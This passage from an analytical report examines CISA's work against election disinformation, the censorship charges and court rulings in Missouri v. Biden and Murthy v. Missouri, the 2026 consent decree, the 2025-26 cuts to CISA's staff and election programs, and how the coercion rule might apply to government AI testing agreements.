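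CISA also answered false claims itself. It listed common rumors about the security of the 2020 election on a web page called Rumor Control and explained what was wrong with them. It published two graphic novels about foreign influence operations and helped the State Department with an online game that teaches players to recognize disinformation. The censorship charge is weakest against this work, because CISA was stating the government's view and nobody's post had to be removed. The work could still be politically dangerous. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Trump fired CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, after Krebs said the 2020 election had been secure.

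Some of CISA's more ambitious plans failed. It hired Limbik, a company that tracks misinformation, and another contractor to build pilot portals for monitoring stories online. The Center for Internet Security tried to build a portal through which election officials could report posts to all the platforms at once. None of these systems got past a test version, partly because the companies that ran the platforms said a single system could not work across all of them. The committee treated the portals as part of a censorship program, but they are better evidence of what CISA wanted to do than of any effect on speech.

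CISA also sought advice from an outside subcommittee on misinformation. Its chair was Kate Starbird, a University of Washington professor who had helped lead the Partnership, and its members included Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's head of policy and trust. In June 2022 the subcommittee recommended that CISA focus on false information that undermined public health measures or important institutions such as elections and courts. It wanted CISA to respond quickly regardless of who was speaking, pay special attention to foreign threats, and support outside groups doing similar work. The subcommittee proposed correcting falsehoods rather than having platforms delete them, but its plan would have taken CISA well beyond voting. According to the House Republicans, one adviser worried that it was "only a matter of time before someone realizes we exist." The subcommittee disbanded within a year or so.

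CISA was trying to help state election officials, but two of their national associations recommended that it stop working on false information online because so much of the material was domestic and it was difficult to tell when a foreign adversary was involved.

After the 2022 election, CISA ended its work with social media companies on disinformation. The inspector general's auditors later wrote, in a review that CyberScoop covered, that CISA had not specified why. A senior official told them only that the agency's efforts had changed with "the evolution of the disinformation mission." The auditors also heard about lawsuits and a lack of DHS guidance.

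### Did CISA tell companies what to remove?

In June 2023 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published *The Weaponization of CISA*. They accused the agency of using technology companies and government-funded groups to monitor and censor Americans, and of trying to hide it (The Washington Times, 2023). In 2025 the Senate majority went further and wrote that it had evidence CISA "directly instructed" companies to moderate particular posts.

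The main document behind the committee's claim is a December 2021 email from a lawyer for Twitter who had reviewed the company's contacts with government. The lawyer listed occasions when Twitter had taken action after CISA either raised "direct concerns" or forwarded an election official's complaint. The email does not establish the committee's claim, because raising a concern is not the same as giving an instruction. But it casts some doubt on CISA's description of itself as a mere messenger, because it describes CISA raising concerns of its own as well as forwarding complaints.

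CISA officials have replied that the agency never censored anyone. According to MeriTalk, they said they helped states notify companies about misinformation in 2020 but never instructed or coerced the companies to act on it.

The companies mostly supported CISA on this point. Meta told the Senate committee that "our content moderation decisions are our own" and that it checks any reported post against its own standards. Meta had met with CISA under both Trump and Biden. Google denied ever having "partnered" with CISA on moderation and said it reviews flagged content regardless of who flagged it. Reddit said its dealings with CISA never concerned content on its site, and Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, had no record of receiving or acting on a CISA report.

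These statements deserve some weight, though a company has an obvious interest in saying it makes its own decisions. The committee did not list Twitter, which had handled the Maryland complaint, among the companies it asked. Microsoft, Pinterest and the publishing site Medium did not reply.

The DHS Office of Inspector General also wrote that platforms could decide for themselves whether to remove or change a post. But its auditors based their account of these notifications on CISA's website and an internal document, and did not interview the companies, so the audit did not independently test CISA's account. In June 2021, the auditors had asked CISA for its contacts at the companies. CISA told the companies about the request instead of giving the auditors the names, and a Meta executive relayed CISA's warning to the other companies that this would be "a pretty tricky context" for answering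 questions. The auditors dropped the request in July.

### Did Congress give CISA this job?

DHS defended the work as protection of critical infrastructure. Jen Easterly, CISA's director under Biden, argued that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure", meaning people's ability to resist false information. When lawyers asked Scully whether critical infrastructure included cognitive infrastructure, he answered, "not through national policy."

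The Senate majority argued that the law did not extend that far. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would damage the country's security, economy or public health. When DHS added elections to this category in January 2017, it listed polling places, storage facilities, voting machines and voter databases. A false post about a voting machine can change how people think about it without damaging it. CISA's cybersecurity powers concern information systems, and the legal definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that the First Amendment protects.

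DHS's outside advisers suggested that a false claim such as "never install software updates" would harm cybersecurity. The committee replied that a true news story about a faulty update might discourage people from updating just as much. If the effect on behavior were enough to give CISA authority, CISA would have authority over accurate reporting too.

DHS did not answer these arguments well. Committee staff asked in January 2024 which statutes allowed the work, and the reply four months later cited none. Geoffrey Hale, who supervised Scully, told staff that he could not cite the code because he was not a lawyer, but that CISA had sufficient authority and had stayed within it. He justified the work by pointing to the threat from foreign influence operations, but that does not explain why CISA handled posts without checking whether they were foreign.

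The Election Integrity Partnership wrote in 2021 that no federal agency had a focus on, or authority over, election misinformation from domestic sources. This put its researchers closer to CISA's critics than to CISA on the question of authority. The Partnership thought private groups should fill the gap, and it urged the government to establish clear authority. The committee saw the same lack of authority as a reason for CISA to stay out.

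The committee makes a strong case that CISA may not act on just anything that lowers public confidence in an institution. Its case against switchboarding is less decisive, because Congress told CISA to coordinate with bodies outside the federal government on infrastructure security, and CISA could argue that forwarding a state election board's email was that kind of coordination. The committee also asked whether CISA had authority to "censor", which assumes that CISA had been censoring.

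The inspector general's auditors accepted that CISA could counter disinformation, but only where it threatened critical infrastructure or cybersecurity. They noted that CISA could not collect and share posts in ways that disadvantaged people with a particular viewpoint. They recommended only the department-wide strategy, which they thought would help DHS handle such legal questions consistently. The inspector general closed that recommendation in June 2023, based on a memo from DHS's general counsel announcing a new group of lawyers to coordinate advice on emerging technology. The Senate committee later learned that DHS had put the group on hold soon after sending the memo and had not told the inspector general.

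## Did courts find that CISA's work was censorship?

No court has made a final decision on whether CISA's work was censorship. In *Missouri v. Biden*, a trial judge and later an appeals court concluded that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court reversed in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were entitled to sue for an injunction, so it did not consider whether the lower courts were right about CISA. The Trump administration settled the rest of the case in 2026.

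### The first injunction

Three months after Missouri and Louisiana sued, five people joined them: three doctors who had questioned COVID-19 policy, the health activist Jill Hines, and Jim Hoft, who owns the news site The Gateway Pundit. Platforms had restricted posts by all five. The plaintiffs blamed dozens of federal officials and agencies, and wanted a court order to stop them from pressing platforms to suppress posts in the future.

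Because the First Amendment does not bind private companies, the plaintiffs had to show that the platforms' decisions were really the government's. Judge Terry Doughty thought they probably could. On July 4, 2023, he issued a preliminary injunction, which restrains defendants while a case continues and requires only that the plaintiffs be likely to win. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Judgment* (2023) granted part of the plaintiffs' request and denied the rest. Doughty also refused to turn the case into a class action, according to Kokotakis's *District Court Judge Grants Preliminary Injunction in Missouri v. Biden* (2023).

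The order barred CISA, the White House, the FBI and several other agencies from contacting platforms to urge, encourage, pressure or induce them to remove protected speech. Much of CISA's switchboarding could have counted as encouragement, even without a threat.

### The Fifth Circuit's two rulings on CISA

The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi. A three-judge panel explained that a company's decision counts as the government's if officials coerced or significantly encouraged it.

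Officials coerce a company when they suggest, openly or not, that they will punish it for refusing. The panel distinguished coercion from persuasion by weighing the officials' authority, their tone, the company's reaction and any mention of bad consequences.

Encouragement is significant when officials have "active, meaningful control" over a company's decision, even if they make no threat. They can have that control by becoming entangled in how the company decides or by helping to carry out the decision. The panel illustrated this with two older cases. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), doctors' decisions to discharge patients were private because the doctors applied their own professional standards, even though they had filled in forms that New York required. In *Roberts v. Louisiana Downs* (1984), a racetrack's decision to deny someone a stall was the state's because state officials supervised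 the track closely and could override its managers.

The Fifth Circuit panel's first opinion, *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), removed CISA from the injunction on September 8. According to a memo the U.S. government (2023) later filed with the Supreme Court, the judges had classed CISA's conduct as "attempts to convince". The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing. On October 3, without explaining why they had changed their minds, the same judges withdrew their opinion and issued a new one that put CISA and six of its officials and employees under the injunction.

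Techdirt's *5th Circuit Continues To 5th Circuit* (2023) printed the old and new passages on CISA together. In the new passage, the judges wrote that CISA was the main organizer of the FBI's contacts with platforms and worked with the FBI to get platforms to cover hacked and leaked material in their rules. They added that CISA used its frequent meetings to push for stricter rules on election posts, and that its staff told platforms whether the posts it forwarded were true or false. Platforms that then removed those posts were acting on CISA's judgment that the claims were false, under rules CISA had pressed them to adopt. The judges concluded that CISA had likely significantly encouraged these removals, but did not find that it had coerced anyone.

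The Fifth Circuit's revised opinion contains weaker evidence about CISA than about some other agencies. The judges quoted a platform telling the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that it could remove several claims "as soon as the CDC debunks them". They quoted no such message to CISA, and they did not identify any post that a platform had removed in reliance on CISA's judgment. They also ignored the agency's standard disclaimer in their passage on CISA. But if CISA staff did judge whether posts were true, they did more than forward other people's complaints.

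The panel found that the FBI had coerced platforms even though its messages were not plainly threatening, largely because companies have reason to fear a law enforcement agency. It cleared the State Department, which had met with platforms to explain foreign propagandists' methods but had not flagged posts or suggested changes to their rules.

### Why the Supreme Court did not decide the question

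The Supreme Court suspended the injunction, took the case and reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three on June 26, 2024. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) is about standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff has standing only if the defendant caused her a concrete injury that the court can remedy.

The plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, so their past injuries were not enough. They had to show a substantial risk that, in the near future, at least one platform would restrict at least one plaintiff's posts because of at least one defendant's actions. Barrett also required a plaintiff to show that a particular agency had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic, and that the platform had afterwards restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic.

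Hoft was the only plaintiff who wanted to speak about elections, so he was the only one who might have had standing against CISA. He pointed to a CISA spreadsheet of flagged posts that included a Gateway Pundit article. But the spreadsheet showed that the Election Integrity Partnership, not CISA, had alerted Twitter to the article, and it did not show whether Twitter had responded. Hoft also complained that Twitter had acted against a post of photographs of Hunter Biden, but the post came from his brother's account, and Twitter had applied its rule against sharing intimate images without consent.

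Hoft had no better evidence about the future. Barrett noted that CISA had stopped switchboarding in mid-2022 and that the government had said it would not resume for the 2024 election. The Senate majority said CISA stopped in early 2022. If Barrett's later date is right, CISA may still have been forwarding posts when the states sued in May, which would make it more plausible that the lawsuit influenced the decision to stop.

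Barrett had wider doubts about the evidence that the government had caused the platforms' decisions. Neither lower court had traced a specific restriction to a specific official. The platforms had been moderating similar posts before the officials contacted them, and they sometimes told the White House that a post it had flagged did not break their rules. Barrett accepted that the government had "played a role" in some decisions, but thought the Fifth Circuit went too far by attributing every moderation decision partly to the government.

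She also wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared "clearly erroneous". For example, Doughty had written that Twitter set up a streamlined process for "censorship requests" from the White House. The record showed that a White House official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told him about a portal for reporting similar problems.

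The plaintiffs also argued that the restrictions violated their right to hear what other people had to say. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over someone else's censorship.

*Murthy* did not decide whether CISA acted lawfully. An agency that broke the law can still win on standing if the plaintiff cannot show that it is likely to harm him again. Barrett stated in a footnote that the Court took no view on whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test for when a private decision counts as the government's. But *Murthy* makes the lower courts' rulings much weaker evidence of censorship, because the Fifth Circuit relied on findings by Doughty that the majority did not trust.

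### The dissent's reading of the evidence

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought the evidence of censorship was overwhelming. He concentrated on Hines, Facebook, the White House and the Surgeon General's office. In 2021 White House aides repeatedly accused Facebook of letting falsehoods about vaccines spread, and told the company they were considering their "options on what to do about it." The press secretary called for action on misinformation and, in the same answer, mentioned the president's support for antitrust enforcement. Facebook tightened its rules several times. In an internal message, someone at Facebook recommended looking more responsive because the company had "bigger fish" to fry with the administration, such as a dispute over data transfers from Europe.

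Alito disagreed with Barrett about how closely a plaintiff must connect a harm to the government's actions. In a 2019 case about the census, the Court had let states sue over a planned citizenship question because it would predictably discourage some households from responding, and the states did not have to identify which ones. Alito argued that Hines was in a similar position. The White House had pushed Facebook to tighten its rules on vaccine posts, Hines wrote vaccine posts, and Facebook then restricted them. Barrett answered that Facebook had begun restricting Hines before the White House became involved, which made it hard to tell whose decision the later restrictions were.

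Alito called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional", and the emails he quoted read more like demands than advice. But he did not argue that CISA had coerced anyone. He relied on angry messages from people close to the president and on references to what the government could do to Facebook, and he cited nothing similar from CISA.

### The coercion rule after *Vullo*

*Murthy* left the tests unsettled, so the best guide to the law on coercion is *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Court decided four weeks earlier. According to FindLaw's summary, the plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Vullo's power over the insurers made it easier to read her words as such a threat.

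The Fifth Circuit had taken its four factors from another appeals court's earlier ruling in the Vullo dispute. That court had used them to find that Vullo had done nothing wrong, but the Supreme Court reached the opposite result on the same allegations, so the factors do not decide a case by themselves. Gorsuch wrote separately that they are only "guideposts", as SCOTUSblog reported, and that the real question is whether someone could reasonably see a threat.

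A claim against CISA would be difficult to win under this rule. Even the judges who ruled against the agency did not find that it had coerced the platforms. They based their ruling on significant encouragement, which was not the issue in *Vullo*.

### What the consent decree covers

After *Murthy*, the case went back to Doughty, who in November 2024 let the plaintiffs request more evidence from the government to try to prove standing. He paused those requests in February 2025, two weeks after President Trump signed his executive order against "federal censorship".

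The settlement is dated March 23, 2026. Doughty accepted it on Wednesday, March 25, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The government would otherwise have had to tell him that day how it thought Trump's order affected the case.

The ten-year consent decree from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them suppress protected speech. The three also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" the companies' moderation decisions. The decree does not cover the White House or the FBI, which the Fifth Circuit had treated as the worst offenders.

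The decree applies only to Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It protects only the plaintiffs' own posts, and the plaintiffs must give the agencies a list of their accounts. By then there were three individual plaintiffs, because two of the doctors had left the case to take jobs in the Trump administration's health agencies. The decree covers Missouri and Louisiana only when their officials and agencies post in an official capacity, so it does not cover the states' residents.

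The remedies are weak. A plaintiff who suspects a violation must first notify the agency, which then has at least 15 business days to investigate and correct it. If the agency does not, the court can only order it to withdraw the offending statement and declare the statement void. Only the parties can enforce the decree.

CISA's switchboarding emails promised not to retaliate, so they seem to fit the decree's exception for information that companies are "free to use as they wish". The decree does not mention significant encouragement, the ground on which the Fifth Circuit had ruled against CISA, although its ban on directing or vetoing decisions covers the most extreme form of it. CISA could therefore probably resume switchboarding, the practice that did most to provoke the lawsuit, without breaching the settlement.

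### Vindication or narrow settlement?

The plaintiffs and their allies treated the decree as proof that they were right. Eric Schmitt, who filed the suit as Missouri's attorney general and is now a Republican senator, called it a "massive win for the First Amendment". His office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) says in a subheading that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. The Louisiana Attorney General's office's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* quotes Alito's phrase "blatantly unconstitutional" in support, but he wrote it in a dissent and was not discussing CISA.

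This reading has some support. After losing in the Supreme Court, the plaintiffs obtained an enforceable consent decree against three agencies, and the government agreed not to dispute that they had prevailed if they asked for their legal fees. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* notes that the *Washington Post*'s editorial board thought future litigants could cite the decree when officials bully companies again.

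But Schmitt's subheading is wrong. The parties agreed that, except where the text explicitly provides otherwise, nobody should treat the settlement as an admission or as evidence on any question of fact or law. The text opens with Trump's statement that the previous administration had censored Americans, but presents this as the president's view, not as a finding by Doughty.

The two sides also had little left to argue about. Trump had adopted the plaintiffs' account on his first day back in office, and his Justice Department was now representing the agencies they had sued. Two months later, when the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in a separate case, *Berenson v. Biden*, a senior official said the Biden administration had "engaged in blatant viewpoint discrimination". Neither side in *Missouri v. Biden* still had a reason to defend what CISA had done, so the decree is better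 evidence of the new administration's position than of the old one's conduct. Even though the parties agreed, the decree requires little of the government, because the First Amendment already prohibited most of what the agencies promised not to do.

### Could a voluntary AI testing agreement be coercive?

None of these cases involved an AI developer, but the rule in *Vullo* is not limited to insurers or social media companies. Suppose a government institute and a developer agree that the institute will test a model before release and report what it finds, and that the developer will decide what to change. If the developer can ignore the report or leave the agreement without being penalized, there is no threat, and the report resembles the information that CISA may still give to platforms.

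Calling the agreement voluntary would not settle the matter, because courts look at the context. An official would probably be coercing a developer by hinting that it could lose government contracts, or face an investigation, unless its chatbot stopped giving certain answers about election fraud. The official would not need the power to carry out the threat personally. For the Fifth Circuit, it was enough that a company could reasonably sense "some tangible power lurking in the background". The US AI institute does not regulate developers, but its parent, the Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips. If an institute official mentioned those controls while discussing a model's political answers, a developer could easily take it as a warning.

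Talk of new regulation is harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts can treat a threat of future regulation as coercive. But in a case the Fifth Circuit discussed, another appeals court found that Senator Elizabeth Warren had not coerced Amazon when she pressed it over its sale of a COVID-19 book she considered misleading. The court reasoned partly that a single senator could not punish Amazon. An agency with enforcement powers would have to be more careful than a senator, even if it used the same words.

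The threat must also target protected speech. Censorship would be a less natural complaint if an official demanded that a developer stop its model from helping people build chemical weapons than if the official demanded different answers about vaccines. The courts in these cases did not have to decide whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech, or whose speech they would be.

If an institute made no threat, a plaintiff would have to argue significant encouragement. The institute would run the greatest risk if it wrote a developer's rules on what to refuse, or told the developer which answers on disputed subjects were false, and the developer relied on its judgment as platforms had relied on the CDC's. The risk is much smaller if the institute measures whether a model can break into computer systems and the developer then applies its own policy on what to release. The developer would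 then be more like the doctors in *Blum*, who filled in the state's forms but made their own decisions. It remains uncertain how much these comparisons would help or hurt an institute in court, because the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit without approving or rejecting its test.

A chatbot user who believed that an institute had made a developer withhold an answer would face the same problem as Hoft. The user would have to show which official had pressed the developer, about what, and that the answer changed as a result. This would be hard to prove if the developer had its own reasons for the change. A developer that had itself been threatened would establish standing much more easily, though it might not want to sue the government.

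The consent decree would not help either of them. The Commerce Department was one of the original defendants in *Missouri v. Biden*, but neither Doughty's injunction nor the one in the decree names it. The decree covers posts on Facebook and YouTube, but not the answers of AI models made by those platforms' owners. The parties agreed in the decree that modern technology does not change the government's duties under the First Amendment, but the court cannot enforce that paragraph. Anyone who accused an AI institute of censorship would have to rely on the First Amendment itself.

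## What was cut at CISA, and did similar units meet the same end?

CISA lost its work on false information in two stages. Under President Biden, the agency itself gave up the most disputed parts. In 2025 the Trump administration removed the staff who remained, then cut much other work that had little or nothing to do with false information, including security help for election offices. By August 2026 about a third of CISA's workforce was gone.

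### The retreat before 2025

When Trump returned to office, CISA had already stopped switchboarding, closed its advisory subcommittee on misinformation and sharply reduced its contact with technology companies. Accounts differ on when that contact declined. Three former officials dated the decline to 2021 in CBS News' *Election systems feared to be vulnerable as Trump administration cuts workers*. CyberScoop's *CISA election, disinformation officials placed on administrative leave, sources say* dates it to 2022, and Nextgov/FCW's *CISA staff focused on disinformation and influence operations put on leave* dates it to some time after July 2023, when Judge Doughty issued his injunction. These may be separate steps in a gradual withdrawal. All three outlets link the decline to the lawsuit or the political reaction.

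The disinformation team shrank too. It had 15 members in 2021, but one of CyberScoop's sources counted four people working on or assigned to it in February 2025. Brandon Wales, CISA's executive director until August 2024, told a House hearing that the work had cost "something less than $2 million" when the agency last checked. That is under 0.1 percent of the agency's budget of about $3 billion.

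CISA had continued some of its disinformation work. Around the 2024 election, federal officials debunked Russian-linked videos that appeared to show election workers destroying ballots. Dana Lewis, a Republican recorder in a rural Arizona county, said that CISA gave her office handouts for voters and that her staff worked with the agency to flag inaccurate claims about elections. Her account comes from a *Washington Post* story in the Daily Herald, *Trump administration cuts teams that fight foreign election interference*. So the new administration still had disinformation work to end in 2025, but most of the work that had provoked *Missouri v. Biden* was already over.

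### Executive Order 14149 and the leave notices

On January 20, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14149, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". It forbids federal officials to take part in, assist or spend public money on conduct that would unconstitutionally restrict Americans' speech. The Constitution already prohibited this, so the ban added little to the law. The order mattered more for its judgment of past work. In it, Trump declared that the previous administration had suppressed speech under the guise of fighting misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, and he told the attorney general to investigate the last four years and recommend remedies. That period began with Biden's inauguration, so it excluded the 2020 campaign, when Trump's own appointees ran CISA.

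Kristi Noem, Trump's choice for homeland security secretary, had told senators three days earlier that CISA was "far off mission" and should stop meddling in misinformation. DHS began sending leave notices to CISA staff on February 5, within two weeks of her confirmation.

Reports of how many people received notices range from seven to more than a dozen, mostly because reporters counted different groups. According to the Daily Herald, the letter went to at least seven people on CISA teams that dealt with foreign disinformation. CyberScoop's source counted eight: the four on the disinformation team, two who had left it within the past four years but still worked at DHS, and two others who handled election falsehoods there. NPR's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump* (2025) added ten regional election security advisers. Adding these ten to the seven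 or eight gives 17 or 18 people, which fits the "more than a dozen" reported in *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (Karnowski and Smyth, 2025).

DHS explained only some of these notices. Its spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, told Nextgov/FCW that people who had worked on MDM or foreign influence operations were on leave while CISA assessed how it had carried out its election mission. That explanation did not cover the regional advisers, who connected election offices with CISA's security services. Two of the people on CyberScoop's list had already moved to other work, so DHS was acting on employees' past work as well as closing a current program.

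### The review and the loss of the information-sharing center

On February 14, 2025, CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, announced a review of every position and program that involved election security, going back to Trump's first term. She wrote that CISA had to be "focused exclusively on executing its cyber and physical security mission" and set March 6 as the date for a final report. CISA has never released the results, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), who asked for a copy in June 2026. Without the results, nobody outside the government can check whether the reviewers found any misconduct.

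Bean also paused CISA's election security work during the review and ended funding for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC). This network provided state and local offices with training, warnings and monitoring of threats to their computer systems. It was partly connected to the dispute over speech, because the Center for Internet Security, which ran it, had also handled reports of suspect posts. But DHS ended support for the whole network, not just for reporting posts. Karnowski and Smyth put the combined cut to EI-ISAC and a second cybersecurity program at $10 million.

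The leaders of the National Association of Secretaries of State, which represents most states' chief election officials, asked Noem in February to preserve CISA's security services. She replied in March that the services would remain available. The House Democrats nevertheless described what followed as a "full withdrawal", which is slightly too strong because some offices still got help. Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez reported in *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* that election officials in a few states got it by leaving elections out of their requests.

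### Reassignments, layoffs and total losses

DHS reassigned many of the staff on leave. A former official told Cybersecurity Dive that by October 2025, everyone the official knew of in the core disinformation group had received a reassignment order. The department was sending CISA employees to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the disaster agency FEMA and the service that guards federal buildings, often across the country, and could dismiss anyone who refused. Later orders went to CISA's chief meteorologist and an employee who worked on ransomware.

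DHS also laid off 176 people, most of them at CISA, during the government shutdown that began on October 1. A spokesperson justified the layoffs by saying that CISA under Biden "was focused on censorship, branding and electioneering." That hardly matched the layoffs, which two officials said hit the divisions that dealt with states and industry and ran a round-the-clock watch center, along with a unit that helped protect chemical plants. The disinformation team had belonged to a different division.

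By November 2025 CISA had lost roughly 1,000 of the 3,400 or so employees it had that February. Some had accepted the administration's offer of paid resignation, and CISA had dismissed more than 130 probationary employees on the day of Bean's memo. In August 2026 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to find out what CISA could no longer do (DiMolfetta, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*, 2026). Republicans worried about the losses too, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026).

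### What Trump requested and what Congress enacted

Trump asked Congress to cut CISA's budget for fiscal year 2026 by $491 million, or 17 percent, and to end the agency's work on false information. Cybersecurity Dive reported that his budget director, Russell Vought, justified this partly by accusing CISA of censorship.

The Republican-controlled Congress accepted much of the cut but kept funding election support. The final act gave CISA about $2.6 billion, down from roughly $3 billion, according to CyberScoop's *Congressional appropriators move to extend information-sharing law, fund CISA*. In the explanatory statement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, lawmakers set aside $39.61 million to continue the election security program as CISA had run it in 2024, with an adviser in each region and funding for EI-ISAC. They also provided $20 million for hiring and told CISA to keep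 enough staff to do the work the law requires. They did not mention restoring the disinformation team.

Trump signed the bill only about six months before the midterm elections, after DHS had gone 76 days without regular funding (GovCon Wire's *Trump Signs DHS Funding Bill Into Law*).

By then Trump had asked Congress to end the election program in fiscal year 2027. In a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the White House again argued that CISA had been "more focused on censorship" than on its real job. The White House put the total cut at $707 million, while other budget documents show a reduction of about $360 million. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) explains that the smaller figure is net of internal transfers and other adjustments.

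Cybersecurity Dive reported that the same request would eliminate 867 positions and leave CISA with 2,865. If the agency really has lost 1,000 of its 3,400 employees, it already has fewer than 2,865 people, so many of the 867 positions are probably vacant, and cutting them would make the earlier losses permanent.

### Cuts to work that judged no speech

CISA provided election offices with security services that did not require it to judge whether anyone's statement was true. In 2023 and 2024 it carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and nearly 1,300 physical security assessments for them. In one of these, a CISA expert inspected the election office in Brazos County, Texas, for free and recommended ways to make the building safer. The county's elections administrator, Trudy Hancock, expected small counties to suffer most from the cuts (Route Fifty's *Trump's cuts to federal cybersecurity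 agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025)). CISA also tested whether outsiders could break into election systems and ran exercises to prepare officials for emergencies such as bomb threats.

Much of this help disappeared along with the disinformation team. Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that penetration tests and live exercises were unavailable before the 2026 midterms (ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026)). Minnesota expected to pay private companies about $250,000 for penetration testing. EI-ISAC survived by charging for membership. Sneed and colleagues found that it had members in 44 states, and that the state paid in some places and local offices paid in others. Former CISA staff now offer free help through nonprofits and technology companies, but some states ban private election funding in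 ways that prevent their offices from accepting it.

States cannot buy federal intelligence. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, told NOTUS that his state had gone from 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 to none (*States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*).

In July 2026 DHS told congressional staff that it would rebuild election support by giving remaining CISA employees new roles as liaisons to the states. A CISA official admitted in a closed briefing that the agency had too few people left to provide its usual help before the midterms. DHS had promised a public plan by mid-August but did not release the 13-page document until September 24, forty days before the vote. The plan lists services and general dangers but no specific threat from Russia, Iran or China in 2026.

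On the eve of the midterms, *The New York Times* reported that CISA would be "largely absent from the action" (quoted in Political Wire, *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). Two years earlier, CISA had run a war room for state and local officials and briefed reporters every few hours.

### The case for refocusing

The administration held that CISA should protect federal networks, help the owners of power grids, pipelines and similar systems, and leave other work to someone else. This was a defensible reason for closing the disinformation team. CISA's legal authority for the work was in doubt, and even some of the election officials the work was meant to help had advised against it. The October layoffs were also consistent with the administration's position, since they spared the Cybersecurity Division.

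Some Republican election officials thought critics exaggerated the harm of the wider cuts. Iowa's secretary of state, Paul Pate, told Sneed and colleagues that his office had learned from CISA how to run emergency exercises and could now teach others. Kris Warner of West Virginia said CISA was still checking his state's public websites for free. He had also hired one of its departing election advisers, though not every state could do the same. Los Angeles County kept a range of CISA's cybersecurity services in 2025, but local offices had to pay for some that were once free.

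Bean had said CISA would concentrate on cyber and physical security, but those were the services that election offices lost. Officials from both parties objected. Al Schmidt, Pennsylvania's secretary of state, told CBS News that no state has "a national or global perspective" on who is attacking elections. Kim Wyman, a Republican who led CISA's election security work under Biden, thought large jurisdictions would adapt but small and medium ones, which were already struggling, would not. Even Pate complained that security costs had "just gone crazy".

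The cuts also damaged trust, which money alone may not restore. In June 2026 NPR reported that local officials across the political spectrum were keeping voter data and security information from the federal government because they feared it would be used against them. Matt Crane, a former Republican county clerk who leads an association of local election officials, said he was "actively discouraging" such sharing.

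### How much does the censorship charge explain?

The charge explains almost everything that happened to the disinformation team. DHS cited the team's past work as the reason for the leave notices, and everyone in the core group appears to have lost their job there. By comparison, CISA as a whole lost about a third of its staff, and the federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025.

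Accusations of censorship explain much less of the other cuts at CISA. The disinformation work cost under $2 million, less than half a percent of the $491 million that Trump wanted to cut in 2026. Probationary employees lost their jobs across the government that winter, including at agencies that nobody had accused of censorship.

Still, the charge did harm beyond its original target. Officials told Cybersecurity Dive that the National Risk Management Center, a CISA division, drew particular scrutiny partly because the election security team had worked there, and DHS later transferred the center's head. The department also used the charge to defend layoffs in divisions that had not handled social media posts. The administration may have wanted these cuts anyway, but the charge still helped it justify them.

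Another possible reason for the cuts to the election programs is that CISA had contradicted Trump's claims that the 2020 election was stolen. ProPublica noted that CISA was among the first agencies he gutted on his return. Senator Alex Padilla, a Democrat, also linked the proposed cuts to Trump's denial of the 2020 result (Office of Senator Alex Padilla's *Padilla Statement Blasting Trump Budget Cuts to Election Security*). This motive is hard to separate from opposition to alleged censorship, because CISA's rebuttals of stolen-election claims were part of what its critics called censorship. In a memorandum of April 9, 2025, Trump accused Chris Krebs, the CISA director he had fired in 2020, both of suppressing conservative views and of wrongly denying that the election was rigged, and ordered a review of six years of CISA's work.

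Concern about censorship does not explain removing an adviser who helps a county secure its computers, but resentment over the 2020 election might. Some of DHS's later actions also suggest that the administration did not simply want CISA out of elections. A few months into Trump's second term, political appointees asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report the results for the White House, according to two former officials interviewed for *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* (Mannix and Clark, 2026). CISA did not do it, but the request is hard to reconcile with the argument that elections had distracted the agency from its mission.

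Most likely, the charge ended the disinformation team, combined with anger about the 2020 election to end most election support, and was only a secondary cause of the wider staff losses. The unpublished review might show whether officials had separate reasons for the cuts to election security.

### What happened to similar units

Several other bodies that worked on false information faced the same accusation. The ones in the United States all closed or lost most of this work, under two presidents and for various reasons.

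| Unit | Legal basis | Started | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's disinformation team | Internal decision, in an agency that Congress created | 2018, as a task force | DHS put its staff on leave in February 2025 and later reassigned them |
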